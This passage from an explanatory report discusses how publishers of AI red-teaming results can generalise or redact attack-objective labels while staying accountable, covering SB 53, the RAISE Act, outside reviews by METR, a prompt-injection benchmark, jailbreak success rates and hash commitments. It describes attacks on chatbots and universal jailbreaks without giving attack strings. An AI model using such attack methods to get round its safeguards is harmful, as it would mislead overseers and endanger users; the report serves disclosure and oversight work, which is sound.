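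According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeals and replaces the 2025 text, so older summaries may describe rules that never came into force. The new text is much closer to California's and appears to adopt its redaction rule, including the duty to explain and the five-year period.

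Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories publish a summary of their safety framework and model reports if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards, but the code does not require companies to explain what they removed. The EU's AI Office receives the full report,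 and the company keeps its supporting documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

### The rules side by side

| Source | Status | Grounds for withholding | Must readers get an explanation? | What happens to the full version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | National security, proprietary methods, anything else inappropriate to publish | Yes, with a third party's statement | The third party receives the withheld details |
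| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Voluntary | Information hazards, protected intellectual property | Yes, on whether redactions affect the conclusions | No stated rule |
| ISED | Voluntary | Safety-critical data, adversarial findings, risk of contaminating training data | Not expressly | Trusted parties may receive more detail |
| SB 53 | Law | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the reason for redacting allows | Developer keeps it for five years |
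| RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Apparently the same as SB 53 | Apparently the same | Apparently the same |
| EU code | Voluntary | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No | AI Office receives it; supporting documents kept for ten years |

None of these expressly covers a general label printed in place of a specific one. They were written mainly for missing material, which a reader can usually spot from a black bar or a blank. A general label such as "Help with stealing a bicycle" looks like any other label, so readers may not realise that it replaced a specific one.

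The gap matters most in law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and a summary is normally less specific than the original. A developer could therefore argue that it had summarised an objective, not redacted it, and so didn't have to explain the change. The Act doesn't define redaction, so the argument might succeed. The EU code leaves even more room for this argument because it calls only for high-level descriptions.

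California's SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This might cover a euphemism for an attack that could kill many people, but probably not a label that was broad but accurate.

A publisher can treat every replaced label as a redaction and avoid having to decide whether the law requires it. The notice needs only a few sentences, and the publisher should already have the information from choosing and approving the labels.

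### A model notice

For its four objectives, the bicycle shop could print this directly above the results:

> Before testing, we replaced the names of four attack objectives with one general label, "Help with stealing a bicycle", because the original names could help thieves choose a method. For the same reason, we combined the results for the four objectives and withheld their separate success rates. Our conclusion that the chatbot needs stronger safeguards depends partly on the separate rates, which the combined rate does not represent well. The report's author approved these changes, as did a lock specialist and a reviewer with no ties to the shop. Approved researchers can request the restricted version, which we will keep for five years.

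The notice gives the number of objectives because readers need it to interpret the combined rate. It doesn't list the four separately, even by code, because a reader might match the codes to an earlier report. The five-year period comes from California's rule. A bicycle shop has no such duty, but it can't fulfil the promise unless someone keeps the file.

The third sentence is the hardest to write. Leaving it out would reveal less, but honest readers would then find 3.75% reassuring, even though the people who had seen all the results were worried. Including it lets a thief infer that at least one of the four methods probably works better than the table suggests. If that is too dangerous while the weakness remains, the shop should fix the chatbot before publishing.

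If the shop had suppressed an objective, the notice would need a different second sentence, such as "We also left out one objective and its results, which the totals do not include." If the shop had used a practice lock, it would have to explain that the results come from a substitute task. A publisher that copies the model notice without checking these points may print a false notice.

### Whether a notice draws attention to what it hides

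The obvious objection to a notice is that attackers can learn from it where to look. Bostrom's warning about visible secrecy supports this objection, as does the alarm that followed the cryptography announcement of December 2026. That announcement was in effect a notice about an unnamed weakness. If a publisher says nothing, attackers see only a dull label and have no reason to be curious about it.

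Generalising a label without telling readers works only until someone notices. A reader who finds the specific label in an earlier report or a partner's paper will learn what the publisher hid and that it didn't disclose the change. She may then wonder about every other label in the report. The publisher would have drawn attention to the objective and lost some credibility.

How much a notice reveals also depends on when the publisher uses one. Suppose that one in ten of the shop's reports contains a serious successful attack. If every report has a notice, its presence tells a thief nothing, and he should still put the chance at 10%. If the shop prints a notice in all the serious cases but only a quarter of the others, the chance rises to

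0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 31%.

If the shop prints a notice only in serious cases, the chance that a case with a notice is serious is 100%. The shop should write its notices before testing, as it does its labels, and print the same basic notice whatever the results. Any sentence about how the withheld results affect the conclusions will still vary, so the shop can't completely hide which cases are serious.

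The placement of the notice also matters, because an asterisk beside one row singles it out, while a notice above a group of objectives applies to all of them. The cryptography announcement could not avoid attention this way because the finding was itself the news, but readers of a system card already expect that testers tried harmful things and that some of them worked.

A few objectives will be unsafe to acknowledge even in general terms, perhaps because the category itself would give attackers a new idea. California's law allows for this by requiring an explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. The publisher can print the same sentence in every report, such as "We may leave out objectives whose existence would help an attacker", and give the details of any omissions to an independent reviewer. Readers would not know whether a particular report left anything out,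 so they would have to rely on the reviewer's statement that any omissions were justified and did not make the published conclusions misleading.

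## Letting others check the results, now and later

A locksmith who reads the shop's report may want to check for herself whether the chatbot needs stronger safeguards. She could repeat the test, reanalyse the shop's records, or accept the figures and ask whether they support the conclusion. A general label makes all three checks harder, though to different degrees.

| Check | What she needs | What the general label hides |
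|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Attack objectives, prompts, chatbot version, judge's instructions | Which locks and tools to ask about |
| Reanalyse the data | The replies and how the judge marked each one | Whether a reply marked as a success would really open the lock |
| Judge the conclusion | Severity, success rates, the shop's limit for releasing a chatbot | Very little, if the label conveys severity and a redaction notice explains the merging |

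She could not repeat the test exactly from the specific labels alone. She would also need the testers' wording, which the shop may keep private so that later models don't train on it, and the same version of the chatbot, which its developer may have retired.

### The dispute over closed testing

Critics object that the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them, marks them and writes the summary. Vaccaro and colleagues complained of brief summaries that nobody can reproduce, and cite the system cards of several leading developers as examples. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether the testing was careful.

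Developers reply that some of the evidence is unsafe to publish, so they show it to outsiders instead. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to know how tests of advanced models can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

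Giving an outside evaluator access is a good answer to the complaint that nobody outside can judge the conclusion, but a much weaker one to the complaint about reproducibility. In most sciences, a sceptic can try the experiment without being invited. Here the developer decides who gets access, and everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Vaccaro and colleagues don't ask developers to publish everything either. For uplift studies, they propose that national AI institutes keep access-controlled repositories and that independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. Auditors could then see sensitive protocols that the public could not. The remaining dispute is mostly about who should control access.

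### Whether a repeat from a broader description is the same test

An outsider who has only the general label could still try to repeat the test by writing instructions based on it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this works. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making one particular poison.

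An AI attacker then wrote 100 attack prompts from each of the 45 versions and tried them on five models. The researchers kept the attacker, its method and the judge the same. After they discarded failed responses, 20,812 results remained.

| Kind of harm | Broadest wording | Middle | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
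| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The wording can matter more than the averages in the bottom row suggest. For physical harm, 13.9% of attacks on GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded model, succeeded under the broadest wording and 5.3% under the most specific. Suppose a laboratory had tested the objective that names a poison, found 5.3%, and published the result as "Physical harm". An outsider who told her attacker to look for physical harm might get 13.9% and accuse the laboratory of hiding something, although both had reported honestly.

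She couldn't correct for the difference either, because its direction varies. Specific wording lowered the rate for physical harm but raised it for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers a model's refusals, while a vaguer request avoids them. A matching rate would also be weak evidence, since two different sets of attacks can succeed equally often.

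The attacker in this study was an AI model and a single automated judge scored every reply, so the percentages may not apply to human testers. The main patterns recurred, however, when a leading proprietary model was the attacker, and again when it was the target. A repeat of the study that starts from a general label is therefore best treated as a new test of a related question.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it. Where the exact text is unsafe to share, they recommend describing it along 13 dimensions, which they drew from a review of 228 exercises and methods. The bicycle shop could print something like this for eight of them:

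| Dimension | What the shop could print |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Each objective named one target and one means |
| Length of instructions | About 120 words |
| Examples | None |
| Definition of harm | One sentence |
| Testers' expertise | Shop staff, no locksmiths |
| Rules for testers | They could lie about who they were |
| Resource limits | Three days |
| Incentives | Ordinary wages |

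These details can matter more than how specific the label is. In the same experiment, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. However, these features were already part of the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets may explain part of the gaps. The locksmith couldn't repeat the test from the shop's list, but if her own test gave a different result, she could use the list to see whether the instructions might be the reason.

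### What each arrangement lets an outsider check

A publisher that keeps its specific labels out of the public report can still let others check them in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who sees the specific labels | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted version | Approved readers | The rates follow from the records, and the general labels are true |
| Outside review | A reviewer the publisher has agreed to | The conclusion is reasonable, in the reviewer's opinion |
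| Private test set | Whoever holds the set | How a new model compares with earlier ones on the same tasks |
| Published hash | Nobody, until the publisher reveals them | The publisher has not altered its record since |

None of these is a general norm for attack-objective labels, though each has a precedent in AI or another field. A publisher should probably combine them, because they cover different kinds of mistake.

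### Restricted versions and three cases from biology

A restricted-access version allows the fullest reanalysis. If the shop approves the locksmith, she can recount the 24 successes, read the replies, and confirm that "Help with stealing a bicycle" is true of all four objectives. She still can't tell whether the shop left out any records. Biologists have tried several times to restrict access to sensitive results, and three cases show what can go wrong.

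In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The government planned a system to give those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

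That system never came into use. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could build one quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The board had recommended restricted access before anyone had worked out who would hold the details or approve the readers, so the only options left were to publish the papers in full or withhold the details from almost everyone.

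The 2013 botulinum case, which Lewis and colleagues used to show the drawbacks of secrecy, also had a nearly circular condition for release. The researchers planned to release the toxin's genetic sequence once there was an effective treatment, but other scientists needed the restricted material to discover that an existing antitoxin already worked. The sequence has since become public.

The most recent case is the closest to AI red teaming. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that screens DNA orders often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they spent months helping the software's makers improve it. The improved versions still missed about 3% of the designs judged most likely to work.

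The paper describes the problem but leaves out the sensitive data and code. IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, holds these in several tiers based on how dangerous they are. Applicants state who they are and what they want the material for, experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The researchers also arranged funding for IBBIS to maintain the service, a way to declassify material later, and a successor if IBBIS can't continue.

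This arrangement avoids the main problems of the earlier two, because it had a custodian from the start and a route to release that doesn't depend on one event. It is little more than a year old, so we can't yet know how well it will last. The shop could copy it on a small scale by asking, say, a locksmiths' association to hold the file and decide who may read it. A custodian with no stake in the chatbot is also less likely than the shop to turn away critics.

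Each additional copy of the restricted version could also be stolen. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A publisher can reduce the risk of theft by letting approved readers consult the restricted version on a computer that the custodian controls, although this may make it harder for those readers to run their own analyses.

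### Reviewers who see the unredacted report

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. None deals with attack-objective labels, but they are the best available record of what an outside reader can find in the text a redaction hides.

METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its pilot review. This is the right way to check a general label because the reviewer can compare it with the label it replaces.

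METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, has the clearest method. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked four questions about them:

1. What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the stated reason?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
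4. Did the missing material matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. For the public safety redaction, METR would have added operational security as a reason. It also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. But it judged that publishing the redacted passages would not have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk, and the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

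A reviewer could ask the same four questions about every general label, and also ask whether the label is true. Unlike a black bar over the text, a label such as "Lock-related assistance" can be false or misleading.

Checking the redactions does not reveal what a publisher left out of the unredacted report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers were not in that report. For instance, it said that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such facts. A red-teaming report could similarly omit an objective that the testers tried, so a reviewer should ask for the testers' original records as well as the unredacted report.

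The best evidence that reviewers catch mistakes is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought it met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that pointed to a higher risk, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore considered the summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Public readers could not have found this error because they saw only a one-line summary of the answers, just as readers of a general label can't see the evidence it summarises.

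METR thought the report's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a field of research. Outsiders can sometimes check a conclusion with evidence that the publisher doesn't control.

Access has improved since then, but the limits on reviewers still matter. In May Anthropic could veto publication, though METR wanted it to be able only to redact. The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was still subject to a veto, was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. For METR's November review of the August report, Anthropic shared a private version and extensive other data, and the stated terms mention only a right to redact. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible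 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so greater access did not lead to full agreement.

Reviewers may also disagree with one another about the same evidence. In its separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. If only one reviewer has seen such evidence, readers cannot know whether another would have reached the same conclusion. A reviewer may also lack the expertise to assess some results. METR's May review did not cover the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, the subjects for which publishers most often use broad labels, and METR says it lacks the relevant expertise in such fields.

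A reviewer who works with several developers could check whether two companies' "biological" rows cover comparable objectives, which no developer can check alone, and report the answer without naming the objectives. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the reviewer would need similar access to the companies' red-teaming records.

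### Private test sets and the prompt injection competition

A private test set lets outsiders learn about new models without revealing what is in the test. Whoever holds the set runs each new model on the same tasks and publishes the rates under general labels. Readers can then follow changes over time, as long as the holder doesn't change the tasks or the judge. They still have to trust the holder's description of the tasks.

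Dziemian and colleagues combined this arrangement with several others when they released the results of their 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection. They built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks and gave different readers different parts of the data:

| Who | What they get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The test kit without the attack strings, and 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model | How their own attacks perform, and whether a few of the real ones work |
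| Anyone who asks | A run of the full benchmark | How a model responds to the same attacks as the others |
| Each participating laboratory | All attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones | Whether the reported successes against its models are real |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | The full dataset | The whole analysis, including comparisons between companies |

The 95 public attacks don't represent the rest well, because the researchers chose ones that had not worked on any closed model. Someone who tried only these would probably underestimate the problem. The two government institutes are best placed to check everything, but members of their staff co-wrote the paper, so a third body would be more independent.

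The plan is hard to copy for sensitive objectives because it withholds how the attacks worked, whereas a general label withholds what they were for. A kit that lets a stranger test whether an agent marks an email as read does little harm, but a kit for a dangerous objective would have to include the objective itself. The publisher could still offer the items in the last three rows of the table.

Private sets also go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed security benchmarks keep using old attacks while attackers develop new ones, and they aim to add to theirs through quarterly competitions. If the shop's chatbot improves from 11% to 2% on last year's prompts, it may only have become better at refusing those prompts. The shop should add new prompts each year and report results for the old and new prompts separately.

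### Publishing a hash now to prove the record later

A cryptographic hash lets a publisher commit to a record without showing it to anyone. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to work backwards or to find a second file that matches. The shop could use one as follows:

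1. Before testing, it writes down each specific label, its general label and its severity grade, and publishes the hash of that file.
2. After testing, it publishes the hash of the full results.
3. When it is safe to do so, it releases the files.
4. Anyone can calculate the hashes again and compare them with the published ones.

The first step is particularly useful here because much of the protection against euphemism and signalling depends on choosing labels before the results are known. Without a hash, readers have to trust that the publisher did so.

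Hashing a short label by itself is unsafe. If a thief knows that the label has the form "Opening Lock … with Tool …", and there are 60 locks and 50 tools, he can hash all 3,000 combinations in well under a second to find the match. The shop should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keep the number secret until it releases both the number and the label. With 256 random bits, the thief would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ numbers for every combination, which no computer could do. If each objective has its own file and random number, the shop can also reveal one label without exposing the others.

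Anthropic uses hashes in this way for flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger held 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the discovery date, status and severity. The project's name and the type of bug appear when the disclosure period ends.

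The middle stage is close to a good general label, since it conveys severity without naming the target. Some entries show two severity ratings, one by Claude and one by an outside security firm. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its hash stays in the ledger. Without this rule, a publisher might commit to several versions of a result, later reveal only the most flattering, and quietly delete the rest.

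The dates are less reliable as proof. Anthropic explains that "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the entry existed by the time someone else first saved a copy of the page. The shop can avoid this doubt by sending its hashes to a newspaper, a public archive or a rival on the day it makes them.

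A hash also can't show that a record is complete or correct. Anthropic's ledger lists only the findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by the same date, about five times the number of ledger entries. If the shop's testers typed the wrong number into their spreadsheet, the hash would preserve the mistake. Hashes therefore work best with an outside reviewer, who can check the record on the day the publisher commits to it.

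### When to release the specific label

The right time to release a specific label depends on why the publisher withheld it.

| Why the publisher generalised the label | When it can release the specific one |
|---|---|
| It shows attackers what a particular model will do | After the developer fixes the weakness and a new test confirms the repair |
| Defenders need time to prepare | On a date set in advance |
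| The idea itself is new and dangerous | After it becomes widely known for other reasons, or never |

The Frontier Model Forum's rule of waiting for a patch or a preset time, such as 12 months, combines the first two rows. The preset time is needed because some flaws are never patched. By Anthropic's count in November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 software flaws it had reported, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the share will probably rise, but a publisher that waited for every patch could wait for years.

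A fixed date has the opposite weakness, because it can arrive while the attack still works. Before releasing a label, the publisher should run the old attack on current models, including those of other developers.

Releasing labels one at a time can also reveal which weaknesses remain open. If the shop reveals three of its four specific labels as the developer repairs each weakness, a thief can infer that the fourth attack still works. Releasing all four together after the last repair is safer. If one of them is too dangerous ever to publish, the shop should say from the start that some labels may stay general permanently, so that a missing label doesn't signal an open weakness.

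#### Transluce's policy

The 60-day limit in Transluce's August 2026 policy is much shorter than the Forum's example, though Transluce and the developer can agree to extend it if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw.

The limit doesn't cover most weaknesses in a model's behaviour and safeguards, because they don't count as security vulnerabilities. To count, a weakness must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. Weaknesses that do count include severe ones related to biological or cyber attacks, and universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request. Transluce decides about the rest case by case, asking, among other things, whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

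Transluce may also hold back some attack strings permanently so that it can test whether a repair works. Otherwise a developer could train the model to refuse the published strings without fixing the underlying weakness. The shop could likewise release the label "Opening Lock Q with Tool R" after the repair but keep half of its prompts for later tests.

Transluce's disclosure timetable has other exceptions. Developers that retaliate against researchers may get no advance notice. If Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access, the agreement may prevent it from following the timetable. A publisher's redaction notice should mention any such agreement, because readers waiting for the specific labels need to know who can delay them.

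#### Open-weight models

Maple and colleagues warned that once people have copies of an open-weight model, nobody can patch them all, so waiting for a repair makes little sense. For this reason, Transluce is especially willing to withhold hazardous details about such models.

Permanent secrecy also hinders companies that build products on an open-weight model, because they can add their own filters only if they know what to filter. Transluce's policy is a compromise under which it may tell the platforms that host an affected system as well as the system's developer. A publisher could likewise give hosts the specific label and keep the general one in the public report, though this would not help with copies on private computers.

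Open-weight models are also the easiest to check later, because anyone who keeps a copy can run the same model years afterwards without the developer's permission. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies whether they could test their closed models, received no answer, and did not test them. For an open-weight model, the specific label may be the main thing a later researcher lacks, so releasing it brings more benefit and more danger than usual. If the objective could lead to many deaths, the danger should normally outweigh the benefit, and the label should stay in the restricted version for as long as people can still run the model.
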